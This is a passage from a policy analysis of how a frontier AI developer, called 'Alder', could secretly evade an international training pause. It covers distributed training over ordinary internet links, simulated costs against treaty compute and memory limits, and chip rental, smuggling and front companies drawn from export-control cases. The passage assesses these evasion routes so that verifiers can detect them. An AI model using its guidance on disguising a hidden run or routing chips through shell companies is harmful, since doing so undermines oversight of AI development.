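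Secrecy would also make the run harder to manage. Covenant-72B's developers changed the training schedule partway through because fewer nodes took part than they had expected, and they changed another setting when progress began to stall. A frontier run would need many more such decisions, made by experienced people who could see what was happening at every site. Each additional person Alder involved would be another who could disclose the run.

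Evidence on quality is also limited for frontier-sized models. Careful comparisons, in which the same model is trained both ways, go up to only 9 billion weights. Covenant-72B had no conventionally trained counterpart, and frontier models are far larger. Slow links may reduce quality more at that scale, or they may reduce it less. The Decoupled DiLoCo team found that its method compared better with ordinary training as models grew. Either way, Kryś and colleagues stress that these methods change where a developer can put its chips and do not reduce the number it needs.

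These training methods greatly reduce the traffic between sites. Based on the encoding that Lidin and colleagues describe, a Covenant-72B node uploaded an average of about 12 megabits per second, roughly as much as a few high-definition video calls, and downloaded about 200 megabits per second. A small site that sends a couple of gigabytes every 20 minutes looks much more like an ordinary business than part of a synchronized run, and Kryś and colleagues warn that its operator could disguise even that pattern.

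## Models of what a hidden distributed run would cost

Nobody has trained a frontier-sized model over ordinary internet connections, so estimates of the cost of doing so in secret come from simulation. Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published one in May 2026. It extrapolates the losses measured in small experiments to larger runs, then searches for the cheapest hardware that reaches a chosen amount of compute. MIRI favors an international halt to frontier development, and Rahman tested a rule that colleagues there had written.

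### The 16-chip limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the ceiling Alder accepted. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The treaty would also forbid anyone to keep a "covered chip cluster" outside monitored facilities. The first version defined this as any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work on the same job.

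Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues wanted a limit that ordinary people would not break by accident but that would make an illegal run on unregistered chips far too slow. As chips improve, ordinary buyers can reach the limit with fewer of them. Parshall notes in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) that one of Nvidia's newer servers, with eight B200 chips, amounts to about 18 H100-equivalents. Every node in the Covenant-72B run had at least eight B200s, so all of them would have exceeded the limit.

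The wording about working on the same job already forbids a scattered run, however small its sites. Enforcing it is harder, because an inspector who found one of Alder's 16-chip sites would see a legal number of chips, and Alder could deny any link to other sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges this weakness.

The limit also allows more computation than it appears to, because the treaty measures a chip's capacity in 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast, at 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and Rahman assumes that the evader trains in 8-bit. At 40 percent of that peak, one unregistered site with 16 H100s would perform 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP in 740 days, which is just under the treaty's ceiling, and two such sites together would exceed it.

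### From operations to a useful model

Rahman gives the evader poor conditions: nodes of at most 16 H100-equivalents, connections of 100 megabits per second, and a regulator who is actively looking. The nodes use DiLoCo, training alone for H steps between exchanges. The simulator then applies two discounts to the work that the chips do:

C_local = C_throughput × η

C_quality = C_local × χ.

C_throughput is the number of operations the chips actually spend on training. C_local is how much compute a single cluster would need to train the same model equally well. The efficiency factor η, between 0 and 1, is the share that survives distribution, and it has up to four parts:

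η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act.

- η_H is the loss from training alone for H steps. Rahman sets it at 1 − α log₁₀ H, where α falls as models grow. For a model with 250 billion weights α is about 0.05, so 50 steps alone cost about 9 percent.
- η_comp is the loss from compressing what the nodes send. It is 0.99 for 150-fold compression, a value based on Covenant-72B.
- η_rep is the loss from averaging copies that have trained on different data. It ranges from 0.90 for a few nodes to 0.15 for hundreds.
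- η_act applies only when several nodes share one copy of a model and pass compressed intermediate results to one another.

In a simulated run with 625 nodes and 250 billion weights, η is 0.15. By Rahman's formula, the steps and the compression together reduce η by only about 7 percent. η_rep accounts for nearly all the rest of the loss, so the number of nodes matters far more than how often they communicate.

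The quality adjustment, χ, penalizes a model whose size is poorly matched to the amount of text it is trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues worked out in 2022 how best to divide compute between a larger model and more text, and Rahman's figures imply a best ratio of about 25 tokens per weight. In plain DiLoCo each node must hold the whole model, so one node's memory limits the model's size. Once a model of that size has been trained on enough text, the evader can only train it on more, with diminishing returns. C_quality is the compute an ordinary run with a well-chosen model size would need to produce an equally good model.

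The simulator's smallest run uses two nodes of 16 H100s, and its result is easy to reproduce:

32 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (6.39 × 10⁷ seconds) = 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Multiplying by η, which is 0.80, gives a C_local of 1.3 × 10²⁴. A node of this size can train a model of 91 billion weights, which is close to ideal for this much compute, so χ is 0.98 and barely reduces the result. Rahman prices an H100 at $25,000, multiplies by 1.64 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the rest of the cluster, and arrives at $1.6 million. This covers only the hardware and excludes electricity, premises, staff and the cost of keeping participants quiet.

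| Target | Nodes | η | C_local (FLOP) | χ | C_quality (FLOP) | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴, the treaty's ceiling | 2 of 16 H100s | 0.80 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.98 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 of 16 GH200s | 0.60 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.96 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $6.3 million |
| 10²⁵, the EU's threshold | 34 of 16 GH200s | 0.37 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.63 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $30.7 million |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 101 of 16 GH200s | 0.26 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.37 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | $91.3 million |
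| Llama 3.1 405B | 625 of 50 A100s | 0.15 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.32 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $441 million |
| GPT-5 (estimate) | 2,880 of 16 H100s | 0.42 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.29 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | $2.32 billion |
| 10²⁶, California's threshold | 4,706 of 16 H100s | 0.39 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.21 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $3.80 billion |

Hardware cost rises much faster than model quality. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP multiplies the hardware cost by 124, but improves the model only as much as using 3.3 times the compute would in ordinary training.

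Part of the reason is that at the two largest sizes the simulator pairs up the nodes, so that each pair can hold a model of 180 billion weights. The two halves of the model must then constantly exchange intermediate results over a slow line. Pluralis's figures give an idea of the delay. In a model of 7.5 billion weights split into 32 stages, each uncompressed handover at 100 megabits per second takes about five seconds, and one pass through the model takes about three minutes. Compression and having only two stages help, but Rahman's chips still spend most of their time waiting. The 4,706 nodes contain 75,296 H100s, which at 40 percent of peak would perform 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 740 days. The simulator's figures imply that they perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶, a fifteenth as much. After both discounts, 2.1 × 10²⁵ remains, less than 1 percent of what the same chips could have done in one building.

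### Breaking a threshold or advancing the frontier

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the result as "frontier-level models" for under $4 billion. The 10²⁶ run crosses California's threshold, which is based on operations rather than model quality. But the resulting model is equivalent to one trained ordinarily with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same estimate that Rahman takes from Epoch AI for GPT-4, a frontier model of early 2023. GPT-5 used about three times as much compute as GPT-4. Epoch AI puts the largest known run, Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 24 times as much as GPT-4. The hidden model would be better than GPT-4 because training methods have improved since 2023, but frontier developers have those methods too.

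Rahman thinks the quality adjustment penalizes moderate overtraining too heavily, since developers choose it to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. This objection is fair for the 10²⁴ run, which uses 1.3 times the ideal amount of text, but not for the 10²⁶ run, which uses 51 times. Even without the adjustment, the 10²⁶ run would amount to a fifth of Grok 4's training compute.

The run therefore makes little sense for Alder. It would break its promise and spend $3.8 billion and two years to get a model worse than the one it already sells. It would do better to continue from its existing weights with reinforcement learning, but Rahman models only pretraining, the hardest stage to distribute.

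Small nodes seem much better suited to generating attempts in reinforcement learning than to updating the weights. In Rahman's H100 nodes, training takes about 14 bytes of memory per weight, so a model with a trillion weights would need 11 nodes acting as one, with all the waiting that involves. Running the model in 8-bit form takes only one byte per weight, so a single node could hold all of it and generate attempts. Updating the weights would still require a larger cluster. The cost table does not cover a run of this kind.

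Under the lower thresholds, $30.7 million buys an evader the equivalent of 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than six times the treaty's ceiling. The resulting model wouldn't match models that already exist, which the treaty would let people keep using. But Rahman assumes that training methods would keep improving by 50 percent a year even under the treaty. After ten years, the same compute would achieve 58 times as much, the equivalent of 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods, which is not far from Grok 4's training compute. A cheap hidden run that would be pointless at the start of a pause could therefore be a serious breach by the tenth year, unless the parties kept lowering both limits. This is one reason Scher and colleagues allow for changes to the thresholds.

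### Faster connections

Rahman chose 100 megabits per second to make the evader's task hard. The cost of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP depends heavily on that choice:

| Connection | Nodes | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 3,082 | $2.79 billion |
| 30 megabits per second | 168 | $118.6 million |
| 100 megabits per second | 34 | $30.7 million |
| 300 megabits per second | 23 | $18.6 million |
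| 1 gigabit per second | 16 | $12.9 million |

A single cluster would cost around $10 million, and distributing the run would add little to that cost with a good business internet line. At Rahman's prices, a node of 16 H100s costs about $800,000, and anyone who could afford that would also pay for a good connection. Rahman accepts that governments could not realistically stop evaders from getting fast lines.

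Parshall, of the Canary Institute, repeated the exercise in November with one-gigabit lines and a modified simulator. The modified version corrected the search for the best configuration and applied the penalty for diverging copies only to the part of a model's error that further training could remove. With these changes, 10²⁶ FLOP needs 298 sites of 16 H100s instead of 4,706. At Rahman's prices the hardware would cost about $240 million, a sixteenth of the original $3.8 billion. Some of the difference comes from the faster lines and some from the gentler penalty, and no experiment has yet shown which version of the penalty is right at this scale. Still, the original estimate is better evidence of how much slow lines raise the cost than of what Alder would have to spend.

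Faster lines don't add memory to a node. A node of 16 H100s still cannot train much more than 91 billion weights on its own, so a cheaper 10²⁶ run would still produce an overtrained model well short of the frontier.

### A limit on memory

The original treaty limit counted only operations per second, so several of the cheapest configurations stay under it while providing extra memory. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips come to 15.8 H100-equivalents, just under the limit, but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1,280 for 16 H100s. That is enough to train a model of 250 billion weights. The GH200, with up to 144 gigabytes per chip, offers a similar advantage. Rahman therefore proposed that the treaty also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, and the current draft does.

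The change would affect few unrelated users. Research workstations with four to eight chips stay below the limit, as does a standard eight-chip H100 server, which has 640 gigabytes of memory. Rendering farms generally use a different kind of memory.

Rahman calculates that an evader would need about five times as many nodes to reach the same quality, and that a 10²⁵ FLOP model would cost roughly 50 percent more. MIRI's earlier blog post also gives five times as many nodes, but says that the cost of training frontier-scale models "nearly doubles". The two estimates may refer to runs of different sizes. A rough check supports a figure between them, since an evader who used A100s could put only 16 in a node instead of 50, so five times as many nodes would contain 1.6 times as many chips.

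In either case, the limit doesn't change the paper's two headline figures, because the $1.6 million run and the $3.8 billion run already use nodes of 16 H100s, which have exactly the permitted amount of memory. The cheapest way to reach 10²⁵ FLOP also uses these nodes when connections are 300 megabits per second or faster.

In Parshall's results, an evader with one-gigabit lines and no memory limit would need 13 sites for 10²⁵ FLOP, 131 for 10²⁶ and 1,313 for 10²⁷. With the limit, the evader would need 15, 298 and 33,838 sites, and the largest run would take about 540,000 chips and cost $27 billion at Rahman's prices. The limit therefore hardly hinders a run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, roughly doubles the number of sites needed at California's threshold of 10²⁶, and makes a run larger than Grok 4's close to hopeless for anyone but a rich state. This makes it useful for a pause meant to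 hold the frontier where it is, but much less useful for a treaty with a ceiling of 10²⁴.

### What the figures assume

**Extrapolation.** Researchers measured the main losses on models of up to 16 billion weights with up to 16 nodes. Rahman extrapolates to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many nodes, and calls the exact values above 10²⁶ FLOP substantially uncertain. Epoch AI's rule of thumb, based on the same scaling experiments, is less pessimistic. It implies that 34 nodes keep about 50 percent of their compute and 625 keep about 28 percent, while Rahman estimates 37 and 15 percent. But splitting a model among nodes could be less efficient than Rahman expects. With eight stages, the paper's conservative values halve the quality-adjusted compute of a 2,000-node run. The rule behind χ is also an extrapolation, since Hoffmann and colleagues' largest run used 6 × 10²³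 FLOP, and Rahman acknowledges that the error could go either way.

The estimates for small runs need the least extrapolation. Seven nodes are fewer than Covenant-72B used in an average round, and a model with 160 billion weights is about twice its size. We can therefore conclude fairly safely that an evader could pass 10²⁴ FLOP with a handful of small sites. The evidence for the claim about 10²⁶ FLOP is much weaker.

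**Two years of training.** A run can last too long to be worthwhile, because someone who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake it. From Epoch AI's model of this effect, Rahman takes the longest sensible duration as

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I),

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware value for money, training methods and spending. Under the treaty Rahman assumes growth of 6, 50 and 3 percent, which gives 740 days. At today's rates the answer is about four and a half months. Two years is therefore plausible only if the pause binds nearly everyone. If Alder alone had paused, its hidden run would have to finish in a fifth of the time and would need more than five times as many chips.

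Rahman's claim that the configurations would exceed the thresholds by wide margins even in six months seems inconsistent with the cost table. Each configuration is the cheapest that reaches its target in 740 days, and in six months the same hardware would do about a quarter of the work. The two-node run would reach roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, well under the treaty's ceiling. An evader could buy four times as many chips to finish sooner, which is still cheap at the lower thresholds, but adding nodes also lowers η.

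**No one finds out.** The cost estimates assume that every site stays hidden until the run ends. At the failure rate that Meta reported for Llama 3.1, one for every 50,000 chip-hours, a run on 75,296 chips would have 36 hardware failures a day. Not all of these need a visit, but Parshall estimates that a technician must visit each site about once a year, or 13 visits a day across 4,706 sites. If each site had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of exposing the whole run, two sites would almost certainly stay secret for the full two years, 298 sites would do so a little more than half the time, and 4,706 sites almost never would. The cheaper runs are therefore also the most likely to stay hidden. Finishing early wouldn't reduce the risk, because a run half as long needs at least twice as many sites.

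**Unlimited data.** Rahman assumes that the evader never runs out of fresh text, and mentions tens of trillions of tokens for the largest runs. That fits the 10²⁵ run, which would need about 29 trillion. For the 10²⁶ run, dividing the operations by six for each of the 180 billion weights gives

(2.5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (6 × 1.8 × 10¹¹) = 2.3 × 10¹⁴,

or more than 230 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion. An evader would have to generate text artificially or repeat the same text many times, and repetition teaches a model less each time. The 10²⁶ run would probably be worth less than the 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the table.

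**Available chips.** Epoch AI estimates that about 12 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, assuming chips enter use two quarters after sale, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of them. The largest run in Rahman's table would need 0.6 percent of the world's stock, and Parshall's version 0.04 percent. Rahman expects that a private company in a market economy could not spend billions of dollars on chips unnoticed, but a company that already had the chips when the treaty took effect wouldn't need to buy any. The treaty would begin with a worldwide effort to locate existing chips. If that effort missed 1 percent of them, 120,000 H100-equivalents would remain unlocated, more than enough for any run in Rahman's table.

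## What export controls show about renting and smuggling chips abroad

No government has tried to locate every AI chip in the world, as MIRI's draft treaty would require. The closest precedent is the American effort, under way since October 2022, to keep advanced chips from Chinese developers. Those developers have got around it by renting chips in other countries, which was generally legal until November 2026, and by using chips smuggled into China in breach of American law. Alder could use either method to get undeclared compute.

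### What the controls forbid

Exporters need a license to send advanced AI chips to China. The US Commerce Department introduced the requirement in October 2022, tightened it a year later, and in April 2025 extended it to the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Nvidia may not sell its more powerful Blackwell chips to Chinese customers at all. The license requirement also applies to sales to Chinese companies abroad, so Nvidia would need a license to sell to a Chinese developer's subsidiary in Singapore. BIS, the Commerce bureau that runs the controls, confirmed this in May 2026 guidance (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026).

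US export controls did not stop a Malaysian company from buying chips and letting a Chinese customer use them remotely, because the controls applied to the movement of goods and rented chips stay where they are. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, identifies two gaps. BIS could have attached conditions on remote use to chip exports to foreign data centers, but it had not done so. It had few powers over data centers inside the United States because there was no export to regulate. Tan suggests that the restraint may have been deliberate, since rentals brought in revenue, let American agencies observe Chinese developers, and allowed Washington to threaten restrictions later.

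The BIS rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, requires operators to have a license for large rentals of this kind. Operators that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get one, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). It is therefore too early to judge the results, and all the documented rentals predate the rule.

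### Four documented rentals

In each case a company outside China owns or will own the chips, and a Chinese customer uses them over the internet. The table also gives the time each set of chips would need to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, Alder's ceiling, at 40 percent of peak speed. It counts one Blackwell as 2.5 H100-equivalents, the ratio that Epoch AI's figures imply.

| Customer | Operator and country | Chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Original report |
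|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indosat, Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells | More than 16 months | Wall Street Journal, November 2025 |
| Tencent | Datasection, Japan | A large part of 15,000 Blackwells | At least 11 weeks | Financial Times, December 2025 |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | About 36,000 Blackwells, planned | About a month | Wall Street Journal, March 2026 |
| Alibaba | Megaspeed, Malaysia | Not known | Not known | Bloomberg |

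INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that builds AI for finance and science, got its chips through a chain of companies. Nvidia sold them to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker in which Inspur, a Chinese company on a US blacklist, holds a stake. In mid-2024 Aivres sold 32 server racks to Indosat, an Indonesian telecom company, for about $100 million. Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres had found INF as a customer, according to Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* notes that lawyers called the arrangement completely legal.

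Tan describes INF's chips as enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That seems to understate their capacity, because in 100 days they would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a fifth of Alder's ceiling and roughly Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4.

Tencent's supplier, Datasection, announced deals for 15,000 Blackwell chips in Osaka and Sydney and described the customer only as one of the world's largest cloud providers. Barron's identified the customer as Tencent, citing a person who had learned of the connection through business dealings in Japan, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. The Financial Times later reported contracts worth more than $1.2 billion for "a significant portion" of the chips, as quoted in Wccftech's *China's Tencent gains access to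 NVIDIA Blackwell AI chips*. Tencent deals with Datasection through a third party. Some later accounts, including Tan's, say Tencent has access to all 15,000 chips, which is more than the Financial Times reported.

ByteDance's cluster would be the largest of the three whose size is known. Aolani planned to install about 500 Blackwell systems for more than $2.5 billion, although it was then operating with only about $100 million of hardware, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*. Nvidia said the plan was legal. A cluster of that size could train a model past Alder's ceiling in about a month, so renting abroad is possible at the scale a paused developer would need.

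Alibaba and ByteDance have also used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers to train their latest language models. One Singapore data center executive called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers, according to TechSpot. Documents that Bloomberg reviewed show that Alibaba uses a Singaporean shell company to access chips belonging to Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* explains that the shell company belongs to a Cayman Islands company, which belongs to Alibaba. Alibaba set up this structure even though the arrangement was legal, and a company breaking a pause would have a much stronger reason to do the same.

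### A training run in Malaysia

*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) gives the most detailed account of an offshore run. In March 2025, four engineers from an unnamed developer flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 hard drives holding 80 terabytes of training data. The company had rented about 300 servers there. The engineers loaded the data, trained the model and took home several hundred gigabytes of results, including the weights. They carried the training data by hand because sending it over the internet could have taken months. At 100 megabits per second, transferring 80 terabytes takes about 74 days.

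The company had rented from the same data center the year before, through a subsidiary in Singapore. After Nvidia and its vendors began to audit more strictly who was using the chips, the data center's operator asked its customer to work through a Malaysian company instead, which both thought might attract less scrutiny. The customer registered one, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The operator would normally check its customer's identity, but in this case it helped the customer avoid attention.

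Preparation took longer than changing the paperwork. Engineers in China spent more than eight weeks refining the data and the training program because they could not easily make major changes once the data had left the country. Alder's engineers could avoid some of this work by logging in from home. But if they stayed off the network to leave fewer traces, they would also find it hard to adjust a run that needed constant changes.

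### How much compute Chinese companies rent

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much US compute China rents from them, and the companies may not know either. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates the total at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents.

King reaches the upper figure by subtraction. Chipmakers sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services leaves 16 million, and removing the chips that American frontier developers use leaves 11 million. Further deductions from a mixed category of smaller buyers bring the total to 9 million. This is the amount that anyone could have rented, so it is very weak evidence of how much Chinese customers did rent. The lower figure is the sum of rentals that journalists have reported, and King thinks the truth is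 probably close to it if those reports are accurate. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reached about 1 million by simulation.

INF, Tencent and ByteDance together account for at most 133,000 H100-equivalents, even counting all of Datasection's chips and the whole planned Malaysian cluster. That is a fifth of King's lower figure, so most of the rented compute comes from less well-known deals. Tan gives no total, but reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted technology through clouds in other countries, and that many customers have reserved Southeast Asian capacity for five to seven years.

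Another approach estimates the number of chips from the work they must have done. One ChinaTalk analyst estimated that China's models need about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in total for training and serving users. A colleague counted chips from every known source and reached almost the same number, and neither had seen the other's figure. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out. A verifier could make the same comparison for a single developer. If Alder's models plainly needed more compute than its declared chips could supply, Alder would have to explain the difference. The method would work much less well during a pause, because a secret model that nobody uses creates no visible demand.

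The American government did not start looking into these rentals until August 2026, nearly four years after the first controls, when the enforcement arm of BIS began a review with two lists. One names countries whose black markets send chips into China, and the other names countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely. The review was a response to the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI that scored nearly as well as the latest American systems. A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and of using others through an unnamed party in Thailand. If a pause is meant to prevent training, the release of a finished model comes too late as a warning, although regulators who learn of a model before its release might still be able to block it.

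### The smuggling cases

Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. Together they cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up about 90% of that.

The larger case concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accused several employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company. According to the indictment, the front company could not have stored or used so many machines, and brokers took most of them to China. Prosecutors explicitly allege that servers worth $510 million arrived there in April and May 2025. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the indictment made the case public.

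Megaspeed, whose chips Alibaba uses, began in 2023 when a Chinese gaming and cloud company split off its Singapore business, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia inventoried Megaspeed's sites and found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. The missing chips are not necessarily in China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none. The company denies wrongdoing.

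Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had long denied that his company's most advanced chips were reaching China, but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smugglers were bringing in computers that contained them. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating Megaspeed. Nvidia later got the impression that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia's inspectors to look at some of the equipment, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he defended his earlier statements by saying he had believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips. His testimony therefore confirms that smuggling happens, but not the largest allegation about a cloud company.

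Nvidia was poorly placed to investigate Megaspeed impartially because Megaspeed was a major customer and Jensen Huang had a relationship with one of its executives, though he denies giving her confidential information. If a pause relied on chip sellers to inspect their own buyers, the sellers would have the same conflict of interest, even without the personal connection.

Chips can also be moved after an inspection. In December 2025 The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had used smuggled Blackwells to develop a model. According to the report, as summarized in Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the chips were first installed in data centers in other countries. After inspections by server companies, the equipment was dismantled and shipped to China. One visit shows only where the chips were that day, so a verifier would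 have to return or monitor them continuously.

Most of the other known cases are far smaller. A plea deal with a company called Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s, and a case involving another company, Janford Realtor, covers 400 older chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, searched Chinese procurement notices and Asian trade data. It found 56 restricted chips that universities and research institutes had bought through little-known companies, and 50 shipments of chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Together these were worth about $15 million, less than 1 percent of the sum in the Supermicro indictment. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem. Searches of public records seem to catch small and careless buyers, while the two largest cases involved government investigators, who can demand documents and stop shipments.

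### How many chips smugglers moved

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's compute and 3 percent of the world's. Epoch combined two estimates, one from the supplying end of the trade and one from the receiving end.

To estimate the total from the exporters' end, Epoch AI starts with the known cases, discounts them for false allegations and for chips that may not have arrived, then scales them up to account for undiscovered cases. It assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of the total, a figure informed by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result depends heavily on this assumption. If 200,000 of the alleged chips had arrived, a detection rate of 10 percent would imply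 a total of 2 million, while a rate of 80 percent would imply only 250,000. Epoch AI's median estimate from this end is 530,000 chips.

Epoch AI's estimate from the buyers' end multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, it assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Mid-range values of 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each would give 120,000 chips, and a few very large dealers would raise that total considerably. Epoch AI then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. Its median estimate by this method is 700,000 chips.

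The two methods roughly agree, which makes their results more convincing, but both depend on what reporters and prosecutors found. Reporters could count dealers because selling controlled chips is legal inside China and dealers advertise. Under a pause that covered every country, the trade would be illegal everywhere and much harder to count.

### Speed, middlemen and late detection

Evaders adapted quickly when the rules changed. In late 2023, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought smuggling was still fairly small but expected it to grow. Epoch AI estimates that it reached 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. After the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of chips in about three months, according to the Financial Times. Enforcement also pushed developers from smuggling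 to renting. Industry sources told Huang and Lin that more Chinese companies were taking their data abroad because smuggling had become harder. If a pause closed only one of Alder's routes, Alder could be using another within months.

Middlemen were easy to find because the business pays well. Datasection was known mainly for data analytics and marketing until it moved into AI computing. Its revenue then rose 933 percent in a year, to about $217 million, according to w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026). An investor who put $5 million into a fund that leases servers in Malaysia told Huang and Lin that the fund's manager had urged moving quickly "before the rules tighten up". There were fewer suppliers than middlemen. Aivres appears in the INF and ByteDance deals and reportedly also supplied Megaspeed. A verifier who could see a few server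 makers' sales records could therefore learn about many customers.

Detection usually took longer than a training run. Indosat bought INF's racks in mid-2024, and the public learned of them in November 2025. American officials were investigating Megaspeed in 2024, Nvidia stopped selling to it in 2025, and the investigation was still open in December 2026. Judging by these cases, Alder could probably finish a three-month run before anyone acted. The risk of later punishment might still deter Alder, since it would have to keep the secret for as long as it wanted to profit from the model.

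### Where the comparison fails

INF, Tencent and ByteDance broke no American law by renting chips, and their suppliers could sign contracts, borrow money and announce their sales. The large volume of rentals therefore shows that the market can supply the chips, but it is weak evidence of how many operators would take the same business if it were a crime. Some would certainly refuse. The smuggling cases are better evidence of willingness to break the law, and they show that some people will do it for enough money. But illegal renting would be easier than smuggling in one respect, because it doesn't require moving heavy equipment across borders.

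The known cases are also a biased sample. They came to light because someone talked, a shipment looked odd, or the quantities were too large to explain. A careful scheme with few participants would be missing from the sample. Detection rates for tax fraud provide only a weak basis for estimating how many such schemes exist.

Export controls have an easier goal than a pause. They are meant to keep China's total compute well below America's, and they may be doing so, since King estimates that China will own less than 5 percent of the American total in 2026. A pause fails if even one developer completes one large run. The estimated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are 22 times what Alder would need to reach its ceiling in three months. But many of these chips went to separate buyers in small lots, so a developer could not easily have assembled them into one cluster.

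China's government does not enforce American export controls and permits the sale of smuggled chips, and American investigators have no power to search Chinese developers' offices. Countries that host the data centers have mixed motives. Singapore, for example, has accused three people of lying about where Nvidia servers were going, but says it has no legal duty to enforce another country's export controls. These governments are in a similar position to a state that joins a pause but ignores what its leading company does, or one that never joins.

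Alder would be far more exposed than a Chinese company evading export controls, because its own government could investigate it directly. That government would have only a few frontier developers to watch, while export officials must look for any Chinese buyer anywhere. Alder would also need its own staff to keep quiet at the risk of prosecution at home, whereas a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia needs only the operator to keep quiet.

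Alder would have an easier time getting the chips. American companies can buy them freely at home. The November 2026 rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but it exempts companies headquartered in the United States as long as monthly reports are filed. An openly owned Alder subsidiary in Malaysia could therefore buy a cluster that a Chinese competitor could not, and the U.S. government might learn of it only from the monthly reports.

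## Identity checks on cloud customers: the rules, and how well such checks work

A front company can rent chips for Alder only if the data center's operator does not know, or does not ask, who is behind it. Governments have long required banks to identify their customers and report suspicious dealings. The policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed extending these know-your-customer rules to companies that rent out AI chips. They argued that a government can control rentals more precisely than sales, because an operator can cap a customer's compute and cut it off at any time. American officials and lawmakers have since tried several versions of the idea. These were aimed mostly at Chinese customers, and an American developer such as Alder could pass most of the checks.

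### What the operator would have to do

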